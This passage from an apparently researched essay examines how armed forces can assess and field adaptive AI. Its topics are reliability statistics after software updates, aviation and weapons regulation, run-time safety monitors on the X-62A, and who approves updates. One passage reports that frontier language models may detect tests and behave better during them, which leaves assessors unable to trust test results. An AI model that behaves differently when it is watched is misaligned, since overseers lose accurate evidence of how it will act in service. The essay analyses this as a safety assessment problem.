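Constancy means that a system responds in the same way to the same situation. Predictability also depends on whether the operator can recognise the situation and knows what response it brings. The five kinds of system therefore pose different problems:

| Kind of system | Does its response stay constant? | Likely source of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed automation | Yes, within a mode | Hidden modes and unforeseen conditions |
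| Frozen learned system | Yes | Inputs unlike its training data |
| Versioned system | Mostly, between releases | New errors after an update |
| In-service learning | No | Changes caused by earlier inputs |
| Adaptive automation | Only if its triggers are the same | Takeovers based on measurements the operator can't see |

Operators have the most reason to distrust a system for changing when it learns in service. Both F/A-18 pilots noticed the unpredictability, and the recorded gains show how it arose. But how much a system changes internally does not reliably predict how much its behaviour changes. The MH-96 adjusted its gains continually, yet it usually gave pilots a steadier aircraft than fixed gains did. The danger was greatest while a controller was adapting, or when something other than a real failure caused it to adapt.

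With a versioned system, the same distrust makes sense for a while after each release, when an operator's mental model may be out of date. It makes less sense months later if nothing else has changed. (Language models are a partial exception because many choose their words partly at random, so even the same release can answer a question in different ways.)

Frozen learned systems don't change, so operators have no reason to distrust them on that account. Operators do have good reason to be careful with them in unfamiliar conditions, because locking the parameters doesn't reduce the risk of errors there. An officer who accepts a target-recognition program because it is frozen may overlook this risk.

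Adaptive automation can be hard to predict even when its rules are fixed, as with the Army's handoffs based on workload. Locking its software therefore would not stop it from surprising operators.

Distrust is therefore most justified for systems that keep learning while in service, and armed forces seem to have fielded very few of these. The systems officers use today are more likely to surprise them after a new release or in an unfamiliar scene than because of something learned on the last mission.

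## How much test evidence survives a change, and what the rules require

A crew that distrusts a new release can wait to see how it behaves, but the organisation that approves the release has to decide how long to wait. For rare but serious failures, the wait needed is often longer than the time until the next release.

### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ (lambda) failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. A poor system could get through those hours by luck, so engineers work out how high λ would have to be for that luck to have only a 5% chance:

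e^(−λT) = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives λT ≈ 3, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after T failure-free hours is about 3/T. An air force that wants to claim no more than one failure in 10,000 hours needs about 30,000 hours without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/T, and the same claim requires about 47,000 hours.

People easily misread this limit. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that 95% confidence usually means that software worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the software has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. To claim that, an assessor would also need a view, formed before the tests, of how good the software was likely to be.

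Now consider a fleet that flies 2,000 hours a month without a failure.

| Time on one version | Failure-free hours | 95% upper limit on failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2,000 | 1 in 667 hours |
| 3 months | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 hours |
| 6 months | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 hours |
| 15 months | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours |

If the fleet gets a new version every month and each one is judged on its own record, no version will support a claim of fewer than 1.5 failures per 1,000 hours. That is 15 times the rate the air force wanted to claim. After 15 months the fleet has still flown 30,000 hours without a failure, but those hours are split across 15 versions, so they can't show that any one version meets the target, even if all of them do.

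A larger fleet would need less time, because the requirement is for total operating hours between releases. But almost no fleet could do enough testing to support some claims. Strigini (2021) cites a RAND calculation that it would take 275 million miles of test driving to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars kill about one person per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic and software systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

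Common errors are much easier to measure. If a target-recognition program gets 90% of 400 representative pictures right, its true accuracy is probably within three percentage points of that, and a developer could repeat the test in an afternoon for each release. A developer can therefore update a program like Maven every month and still know how often it is wrong on ordinary cases. But monthly updates make it hard to support claims about failures too rare to expect before the next update.

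### Cheap hours in a simulator

Simulators can make up for the shortage of flying hours. Frank Kendall's account of the AI-modified F-16 suggests that a new version could easily accumulate 30,000 simulated hours before its first flight.

The limit then applies to failures in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out something that matters in the air, no number of simulated hours will reveal the problem. A simulator that ignored the wake of the aircraft ahead, for example, could not have reproduced the F/A-18's severe oscillation in formation flight.

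When tests are easy to run, developers are also tempted to try many versions and keep whichever one passes. Suppose 20 candidates each fail on average once in 10,000 hours, the highest rate the air force will accept. Each has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 simulated hours without a failure, but the chance that at least one of them does is 64%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the developers would have to test each candidate for about 60,000 hours.

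*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which discusses robots that change over successive generations, notes that developers who use test results to improve the next version partly fit that version to the tests. If they run the same tests again, they therefore need fresh evidence or a statistical correction.

### When an old record still counts

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508 accepts experience from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Under this rule, a release with one changed line of code is treated roughly as a completely new system, which they suggest is too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record should count for something, though it is difficult to work out how much.

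Their approach is conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as test results come in, but few assessors can justify so many numbers. In the conservative version, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation finds the most pessimistic conclusion that fits those beliefs and the test results.

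Even one such belief can save a lot of flying. Suppose the engineers aimed for one failure in a million hours, and the air force wants to be 95% sure of at most one in 10,000. Applying the formula that Salako and colleagues describe to the same fleet gives:

| Confidence before flying that the version meets the engineers' goal | Failure-free hours needed | Time at 2,000 hours a month |
|---|---|---|
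| 50% | about 29,700 | 15 months |
| 80% | about 15,700 | 8 months |
| 90% | about 7,500 | 4 months |

The assessor has to justify that confidence for each version with evidence such as code analysis or the developers' record with similar software. At 90% confidence, a version would still need four months of flying, so monthly releases would be too fast.

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider systems such as reactor protection software, which acts only when called on, so they measure the probability of failure per use. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that its replacement is no worse.

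Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 11%, even though the system is probably better than a good one. The figure is this high because the two beliefs leave up to 11% of the probability unaccounted for, and the calculation assumes that the new system always fails in those cases. Testing quickly removes such extreme possibilities.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
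|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected failure probability | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| The same, if the assessor is also 50% sure that the old system never fails | 0.47% | 0.036% | 0.0037% |

In the first row, the result stops falling at 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000 uses, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor never said how likely the old system was to be better than that, so the calculation does not assume that either system is. This limit disappears if the assessor believes the old system might be perfect.

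That belief can be reasonable for a short program that shuts down a reactor, but it is hard to justify for an image classifier with known errors. Assessors can therefore seldom make the most helpful assumption for learned systems. A detailed record of the old system and strong confidence in the improvement can together also lower the floor.

Moderate confidence that a new system is better than the old one may not reduce the testing it needs. Littlewood and colleagues compared their method with a standard calculation that ignores the old system. For one claim, an assessor who was 90% sure of the improvement needed 100,000 failure-free runs, against about 40,000 by the standard calculation. For a stricter claim, an assessor who was certain of the improvement needed 100,000 runs, against 175,000 by the standard calculation. The two methods measure slightly different things, but a belief that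 the new system is probably better is clearly a weak reason to shorten testing.

### How an improvement can hide a fault

Littlewood and colleagues prove that treating an old version's record as a cautious starting point for assessing a new version can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be at least as good.

For example, suppose an assessor thinks the old version's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 uses or one in ten. The new version then passes 100 tests. A system that fails once in ten uses would almost never pass them all, so an assessor who assumed the same odds for the new version before testing will now expect it to fail about once in 10,000 uses.

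But if the old version was the bad one, the developers may have improved it from one failure in ten to one in 100. That would turn an obvious fault into one the tests can easily miss, because a system that fails once in 100 uses still passes 100 tests 37% of the time. Allowing for this possibility, the assessor should expect about one failure in 360 uses, which is 27 times worse.

How much old evidence helps also depends on why the assessor expects an improvement. Salako and colleagues distinguish several reasons. Better development methods usually produce better software, but this program could be an exception. Fixing a bug usually helps but sometimes introduces a new one. Adding an independent safety monitor gives a stronger argument, because the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too.

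An update that is fully compatible in Bansal and colleagues' sense has the same property, because it gets right everything the old version got right. The language-model updates that Sheng and Lu examined fell far short of full compatibility. Such an update could raise average accuracy and still leave a crew worse off, if the crew's missions contain more of the cases that only the new version gets wrong.

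More old evidence can also increase the amount of new evidence needed. In one example, a self-driving car moves to a second city, and the assessor is fairly sure that the new city is no harder. Failure-free miles in the first city can reduce the number needed in the second, but beyond a certain point they increase it without limit. This happens because the assessor has not ruled out that the car is almost perfect in the first city and poor in the second, and a very long failure-free record makes it more likely that the car is almost perfect in the first. An assessor who finds this conclusion silly can add a belief that rules it out, but needs evidence for that belief.

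In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much a self-driving car's failure-free driving in winter can count as evidence for summer. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in winter can replace only about 120 in summer. The researchers keep the software the same and leave updates to future work. In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) consider changed systems, for assessors who already have some confidence that the system has no faults.

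| Work | What carries over | What the assessor has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Littlewood and colleagues | The old system's record, to its replacement | Same job and environment, and a stated confidence that the new system is no worse |
| Salako and colleagues | A record from another version or environment | A specific, justified reason to expect no decline |
| Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini | The record from before a change | Some confidence that the system has no faults |
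| Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues | Winter driving, to summer | Unchanged software, and a summer that is probably no more dangerous |

The worked examples in the first, second and fourth of these also assume that no failures have occurred and that one outcome does not affect the next.

More cautious assumptions can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many failure-free uses an assessor would need to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also succeed. An assessor who starts out believing that every failure probability is equally likely needs 4,602. One who commits to only part of that belief, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 46,861.

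They also discuss what to do when a test reveals a fault. Littlewood and Wright had earlier found that, after a fix, it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. With the first of those two starting beliefs, one failure then raises the total from 4,602 uses to 9,229. A developer who releases a fix every month and resets the count each time may therefore be overstating the system's reliability.

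### Why freezing the software is not enough

An air force could avoid many of these problems by not changing the software for 15 months. Even then, its 30,000 flight hours would support the claim only for similar flying.

Suppose enemy jamming, or a realistic imitation of it, was present for 1% of those hours. The fleet then has only 300 failure-free hours with jamming, so the limit on the failure rate in those conditions is 3/300, or one failure in 100 hours. If a war brings jamming half the time, the data can no longer rule out one failure per 200 hours of flying. The claim is now 50 times weaker, even though the software has not changed. Patriot crews had a version of this problem in Iraq, where many friendly aircraft were flying.

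Repeating similar tests also adds little evidence. If 1,000 trials all use the same route in the same weather, a system that passes the first will probably pass the rest. In the extreme case Salako and Zhao describe, every outcome repeats the first one, so a system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 uses would have a 99.99% chance of passing the whole series, whatever its length.

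This matters even if an assessor thinks it unlikely. When Salako and Zhao gave it a probability of 5%, their worst-case calculation showed confidence in the system rising with the first passes, peaking and eventually falling towards zero. A very long perfect run can mean that the software is good, but also that the tests are too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), found that a few failures can sometimes leave an assessor more confident than none, presumably because they show that the tests can expose a fault.

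Test results for language models are open to further doubt because recent frontier models often suspect that they are being tested, as Anthropic's system card of November 2026 describes. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results overstate how well it will behave in service. A model might also mistake a real operation for an exercise.

Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a model is safe, and gives a 15% chance that it is unsafe both in tests and in service and a 5% chance that it is unsafe only in service. Enough failure-free tests will nearly rule out the first kind of unsafe model, but they can't distinguish the second kind from a safe one. So however many tests the model passes, the assessor's confidence can't exceed 80/85, or about 94%, which is too low to meet a 95% requirement.

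A model may suspect a test and still behave as it would in real use, so 5% may be far too high for a particular model. But the assessor has to get that number from a source other than more tests of the same kind, such as secret monitoring in real use. Fixed systems can have this problem too. Volkswagen's diesel engines used rules written by engineers to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. The new risk is that a model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone having asked for it.

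All of these calculations also depend on good records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's next move or intervenes. If the log shows that the monitor was wrong but not whether it missed a danger or intervened unnecessarily, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be careful.

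Some failures are hard to label. When the monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it from the data. The same applies when Auto-GCAS pulls up an F-16 whose pilot might have been about to pull up anyway.

### What regulators require after a change

The FAA's 2024 roadmap divides AI by whether it changes in service. "Learned" AI covers frozen learned systems, and versioned systems between releases, while "learning" AI keeps learning in service.

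A manufacturer can collect data in flight, retrain a learned AI system and release an update, but "each new version is subjected to safety assurance". The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often manufacturers can update. It wants the methods used to assure a revision to be "sufficient and proportional", but it doesn't set a number of test hours or a rule for how much of the previous version's evidence still counts.

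The FAA suggests that learning AI may need new regulations, such as active monitoring or repeated certification, but it made this work a lower priority. In July 2024 it thought that internationally agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, but it expected learning systems to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

The roadmap is a plan for civil aviation and does not certify anything. The FAA thinks its existing regulations will be adequate for learned AI because they require manufacturers to show that equipment does its job safely, whatever technology it uses. Its detailed software guidance is not adequate for learned AI because it relies on traceable requirements. For now, manufacturers and the FAA agree on criteria for each project, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm.

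The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, but it covers only models that are fully trained before use, not those that keep learning in operation. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for detailed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, for public comment. The proposal is not binding until the agency adopts it.

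Both regulators hope to rely on a joint industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards. Its working titles are ARP6983 and ED-324. In 2024, the FAA described it as a standard for learned AI and gave its completion date as "TBD".

American weapons fall under separate policies, mainly Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. That version requires further verification and testing after any change to a weapon that follows its initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features have not become worse. This includes regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new software. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or intended environment can also require another review by senior officials.

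The directive makes no exception for changes that a machine makes by itself. Read literally, it would require new tests whenever a weapon adjusted its own parameters in the field. This would rule out most in-service learning, which the directive does not mention.

Regression tests are good at catching the loss of a known strength, such as when an update makes a target-recognition program worse at night. They are much worse at catching rare failures, because they cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Even if a new version passes all of them, the evidence from its predecessor's 30,000 hours does not carry over to it.

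The directive covers weapons, but much of the AI that officers use gives advice. Software such as Maven, which suggests targets but doesn't fire at them, seems to fall largely outside the directive. Such software is also likely to be updated most quickly, given the Department of War's 30-day rule.

### Whether the line is in the right place

The statistics support the FAA's special treatment of systems that learn in service. Testers could in principle treat the learning procedure as fixed and test that, but they would need to sample whole histories, because such a system's behaviour depends on its past.

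Suppose 15 aircraft each learn independently for 2,000 hours without a failure. That gives 30,000 hours of testing but only 15 learning histories. At 95% confidence, up to 18% of all such histories could still lead to a failure within 2,000 hours. A fixed system that fails at a rate of at most once in 10,000 hours also has up to an 18% chance of failing within 2,000 hours. But its record still applies to the next 2,000 hours because the system will behave as it did before, whereas nobody has tested the learning aircraft beyond their first 2,000 hours of learning.

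The distinction is less helpful among systems that don't learn in service. A frozen program with 15 months of flight experience and one introduced last week both count as learned AI. If a developer replaces the second program every month, no version builds up more than a month's record, which for claims about rare failures is hardly better than having a system that changes constantly. Requiring assurance for each version addresses this in principle, but how well it works depends on what assessors accept as proportional. Given the statistics, they should probably be wary of accepting a good record from the previous version plus a general belief that the new one is better.

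Some learning systems may deserve easier treatment than they get. Engineers can examine a limited set of behaviours in an adaptive flight controller that can change one gain within a narrow range, whereas a retrained neural network may differ from its predecessor almost anywhere. The network is harder to assess, but it gets the easier treatment because it is classed as "learned" and the controller as "learning".

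A line based on evidence would instead depend on how rare failures must be, how many representative hours the current version has, and what justifies counting hours from earlier versions. Monthly updates to a program that sorts maintenance reports would be of little concern, because its errors happen often enough to measure and do little harm. Monthly updates to software that can fire a weapon would need nearly all of their evidence before release, from simulations and engineering analysis, because each version would be replaced before its service record could show much about how rarely it fails.

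## Ways to field adaptive systems under human command

When each new version needs fresh evidence, it helps to keep the most important safety software out of the update. Run-time assurance does this with a simple, verified monitor that can override a complex controller near a safety limit. Developers can then replace the controller every month while the unchanged monitor builds up a long record.

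In run-time assurance, a monitor checks a controller's output. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, call the controller a black box because people can't follow how it reaches its output, and the monitor a white box because engineers know exactly how it works. They think this is the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove more about neural networks themselves. Auto-GCAS already works this way, with the pilot as the black box.

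### How a monitor enforces an altitude limit

Suppose an AI must not take a jet below 18,700 feet. The monitor has a backup manoeuvre, a wings-level pull-up, which takes half a second to begin and then slows the descent by 60 feet per second every second. If the monitor waited until the jet reached 18,700 feet, the jet would go through the floor while pulling up. So, many times a second, the monitor calculates how much height the backup would use if it began now:

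height needed = 0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 60)

Here v is the rate of descent in feet per second. The first term is the height lost before the pull-up begins, and the second is the height lost during it.

| Rate of descent (feet per second) | Height needed (feet) | Altitude at which the monitor takes over (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 133 | 18,833 |
| 200 | 433 | 19,133 |
| 300 | 900 | 19,600 |

The monitor switches to the backup when the jet has only just enough height left for the backup to work. This condition doesn't depend on why the AI is diving or which version is flying.

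The guarantee depends on how accurately the monitor models the aircraft. If damage weakened the pull-up from 60 to 40 feet per second squared, a jet descending at 300 feet per second would need 1,275 feet to level off and would end up 375 feet below the floor. Engineers can add a safety margin, but the monitor will then interrupt more often when nothing is wrong, which can lead operators to switch it off.

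Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flight tests of a gentler design called Guardrails. It flew in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Guardrails doesn't switch abruptly to the backup but mixes its commands with the pilot's:

command sent = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × backup command

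The weight w is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from a limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can still keep it safe. When w is 0.25, a pilot command of 0.5 g and a backup command of 2.5 g combine into a command of 1 g.

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. Guardrails kept the aircraft within both limits. Guardrails also completed the rest of its 14 tests, some of which combined altitude limits with a boundary on the map and a limit on g-forces.

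Guardrails intervened relatively far from the floor, and when the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bounced gently as control shifted back and forth. A stronger override would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control. The aircraft also exceeded its 4-g limit by fractions of a g because its actual response was more complicated than the modeled one.

A human flew all of these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related monitor over a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. An AI might push against a limit more often than a human does, or in stranger ways, so a monitor's record with human pilots doesn't fully show how it would perform with an AI.

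### Harms that have no simple limit

A monitor that enforces an altitude limit can keep an aircraft from hitting the ground, but it doesn't improve the AI's decisions. The AI can stay above the limit and still waste fuel, abandon the pilot it is supposed to protect, or attack the wrong aircraft.

Some limits on weapons are easy to check. A simple software monitor can block a shot outside a set area, after a set time, or at a location on a no-strike list. But no instrument can measure whether a truck is carrying soldiers or civilians the way an altimeter measures altitude. To check the AI's answer, the monitor would have to tell soldiers from civilians itself, which is the problem the AI was meant to solve. A second classifier could catch some mistakes, but it might miss the same things as the first, and it would make the monitor too complex to verify thoroughly.

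A safe backup is also harder to find, since holding fire can be as disastrous for a missile-defence crew as a wrong shot. Run-time assurance therefore works well against the fear that a drone will hit the ground or another aircraft, but it doesn't do much to answer the F-16 pilots' question about who makes the hard decisions.

### Learned agents in a real fighter

The best public example of AI that changes while its limits stay fixed comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's *ACE* says the programme aims to increase trust in combat autonomy, using dogfighting as the test problem. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their AI agents onto the X-62A aircraft in December 2022 and flew it several times over a few days.

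The aircraft could switch quickly from one AI to another. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that on 9 December one AI flew the jet, and less than two hours later it took off again to test a completely different AI.

These fast changes were possible because the safety system stayed the same. According to The Air Current, the X-62A's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, and did not change when the AI was added. If the aircraft exceeds a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software and the safety pilot takes over. The Air Force Research Laboratory quotes an official from another programme on the same jet, who said his team could update its agents with flight data and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness problems.

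The ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). In one four-week period, the team changed more than 30,000 lines and refined up to 8 million neural-network parameters per agent (The Aviationist, 2024, *AI Agents in Action*). Developers trained the agents on the ground, so the agents were versioned systems, though some versions lasted only hours.

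The programme ended with dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots could disconnect the AI at any time, but Kohler reports they never had to during the dogfights.

That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even 21 trouble-free flights with identical software would not rule out pilots needing the switch on up to 13% of flights, and here the software kept changing. It is also unclear how well the agents fought. An AI had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in an earlier simulated contest, but officials refused to release the results of the real dogfights, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

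### More sensors and more aircraft

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A as too expensive and slow for preparing more than a thousand drone wingmen, and noted that it had no real-world sensors. The Air Force has since dealt with the sensor problem. In April 2026, AI agents used live infrared sensor data to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. Test Pilot School students had also flown more than 100 test points with a missile-evading AI (The Aviationist, 2026).

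A single aircraft still can't produce much evidence. In a 2022 briefing, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Colonel Dan Javorsek, who commanded an Air Force test unit, compared the Air Force with the makers of self-driving cars. He said the car makers had thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles, nearly all with a human ready to take over. The Air Force had one X-62A and very few flight hours. Javorsek wanted the Air Force to turn ordinary crewed aircraft into test aircraft and count the hours between disengagements.

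The Air Force has begun fitting standard F-16s with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The kit comes from a programme called VENOM and leaves the jet's core software unchanged. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown an F-16 fitted with the kit. Several F-16s will carry it, so test hours should build up faster.

All these aircraft have someone aboard to take over. A drone wingman doesn't, so when its monitor disconnects the AI, other software has to fly the aircraft to safety. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) is a hazard analysis for a planned test of an AI wingman. It relied on a safety pilot as well as run-time assurance, and limited the test to daylight, two aircraft and no enemy. These precautions are sensible, but a good record under them would be weak evidence of how a drone would perform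 alone in combat.

### Measuring pilots' trust in flight

ACE also tried to measure whether pilots trusted an AI that was flying them. It gave the pilot another task and tracked how often he looked up to check on the AI.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to measure trust with nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that flew the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they checked on it, and how hard they were working. These measures could indicate trust, but the researchers could not yet tell whether a pilot trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

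A display could help pilots divide their attention. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an "attention calibration system" in real combat manoeuvres, with an agent that only appeared to be in control. With the system on, pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The better performance is more reassuring than the higher trust, which would be a bad sign if the agent didn't deserve it.

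The most important question about updates, how they affect pilots' trust, remains open. The ACE team changed its software between flights and developed ways to measure trust, but there seems to be no public comparison of pilots' trust in an agent before and after a change. The VENOM flights would be a good place to make one. Researchers could have the same pilots fly with two versions, tell only half of them about the switch, and compare how often each group checks on the AI.

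### Keeping the flying separate from the tactics

Drone wingman programmes divide the software into two parts to limit how much an update can disturb. Flight-critical software keeps the aircraft stable, follows commands such as a heading or altitude, and lands it. Mission software decides where to go and what to do there. For its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the US Air Force uses a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, to define how mission software communicates with the aircraft, so one company's mission software can run on another company's drone.

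According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, engineers installed an agent from a third-party developer on the X-62A during the April 2026 tests. They also tested stronger safety rules that stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users.

If the flight software stays separate from the tactics, the evidence that the drone can fly and land still applies when the tactics change. A pilot who has learned how closely the drone holds formation can keep relying on that too, as long as the flight software controls the spacing.

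The two parts can still interact badly. Each turn the mission software commands may be acceptable on its own, but a rapid series of them could make the aircraft oscillate. Engineers therefore have to test the combination after an update, though they may not need to repeat every test of the flight software.

The division also limits the drone's performance. If all learning stays in the mission software, the drone can't use an adaptive flight controller to compensate for damage. The decisions that worry pilots most, such as which target to attack, are also in the mission software, which is the part that changes most often.

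### From new data to a new release

Developers can avoid in-service learning in mission software by collecting data during missions and retraining it on the ground. Crews then know that the system will not change during a mission. The drawback is that a lesson from Monday's mission may not reach the aircraft by Friday.

Regression tests before release are most useful if developers set a limit for each type of case as well as for the total. A rule might block any release that loses more than one percentage point at night, even if it gains five by day. Developers should also add every failure from service to the tests, and keep some tests secret from the people who train the system. Training for update compatibility can reduce the number of losses, but developers still need to check for them.

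The next step is to run the new version silently. It receives the same live data as the old version, but only the old version's output reaches the crew. Suppose two versions of a target-recognition program each judge whether 10,000 vehicles are military, and they disagree about 400. Because the answer is yes or no, exactly one version is right in each disagreement. Analysts check those 400 and find that the new version is right in 250 cases and the old version in 150.

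The new version is one percentage point more accurate overall, but it makes 150 errors that the old version did not. If 120 of those happened at night, the crew needs to know that before the switch. The comparison takes little work because analysts can skip the 9,600 vehicles on which the versions agree, but it misses any mistake that both make.

Silent running works much less well for software that acts. If the old version turns a drone left when the new one would have turned right, within seconds the new version is reacting to a situation it would not have got into. Developers can compare individual decisions this way, but they need simulations or flights with the new version in control to find out where a series of decisions leads.

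A release could then go to one squadron first. Its pilots would find some of the problems and could explain them to the others, as F-16 pilots did with Auto-GCAS. In the meantime, two squadrons would fly drones that look identical but behave differently, so each drone should show its pilot which version it is running.

Crews also need time to practise with the new version, especially on the cases it has started to get wrong. Javorsek recommended introducing automation one feature at a time, as car makers do, so that trust can grow with each step. Crews then need more training sessions, though each is short. If a release arrives every month and a unit needs two weeks to retrain, the unit will spend about half its time retraining.

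Keeping the old version ready reduces the harm from a bad release. But returning to it restores its faults, including any security holes that the update had closed, and crews have to remember how both versions behave. For commercial models, the armed forces would need a contract that stops the supplier from withdrawing the old version.

### Who may approve an update, and who may refuse it

Neither the developer nor the unit using the system should decide on an update alone. The developer knows best what has changed but may not know what the unit will be doing next week. The unit knows its mission but can't work out what has changed by examining a neural network.

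American rules already give users some say. The military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks hazards by severity and likelihood, and requires a representative of the users to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. But an update could move a program's errors from day to night without changing the overall risk. The standard might then not require the users' agreement, even though a unit that fights at night would be much worse off.

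A commander in the field should normally be able to delay an update, because a unit due to fly a difficult mission tomorrow has good reason to keep the version it trained with. But if every unit could refuse indefinitely, the force would soon have many versions in service, and pilots could no longer assume that another squadron's experience applied to them. As a compromise, commanders could postpone an update until the current operation ends, unless it fixes a dangerous fault. Pilots could keep the power to switch the AI off, which matters more in flight than the choice of version. The Army's experiment with voluntary handoffs also gives some reason to leave that kind of control with them.

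The way updates are handled affects who is to blame when something goes wrong. Suppose a commander trains with one version of a system, an update replaces it, and the new version causes a strike on the wrong building. If she knew about the new version's weakness, had time to retrain her crews and could have kept the old version, she is responsible for deciding to use the new one. If the update was installed without her knowledge, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever approved it. Investigators can only tell these cases apart if the unit records which version was running and what the commander knew about it.

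When a system keeps learning in service, no one has approved the exact version that makes a mistake. An official would have to accept in advance every version the system could become, which is hard to justify for a large network that chooses targets.

### When waiting is the greater danger

These checks take time, and in war a delay can be deadly. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to a small timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and the error had grown large enough to make the system search for the missile in the wrong place. The Army had already corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

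An enemy can also study a system that never changes. Because the system stays the same, enemy crews can learn from one another's experience with it, just as pilots can. If one enemy crew discovers that a certain paint pattern fools a target-recognition program, every other crew can copy the pattern until the program changes.

This is a strong case for fast updates but a weaker one for learning during missions. An enemy who knows that a system learns from what it observes can show it misleading examples, perhaps by driving decoys past it for a week. Developers who retrain a system on the ground at least have a chance to notice them.

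Armed forces can sometimes adapt quickly without changing much. They already update an aircraft's library of enemy radar signals separately from its main software, so pilots don't have to fly differently when a new threat appears. This is harder with learned systems, because retraining a network to resist one kind of jamming can change its output in unrelated situations. Even a quick update meant to change only one thing therefore still needs regression tests.

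How much checking to skip should depend on what the old version is doing wrong. If it is failing against a threat that crews face every day, they may have time for just a few days of tests and silent running. If the new version only scores slightly higher, they can wait for the full checks.

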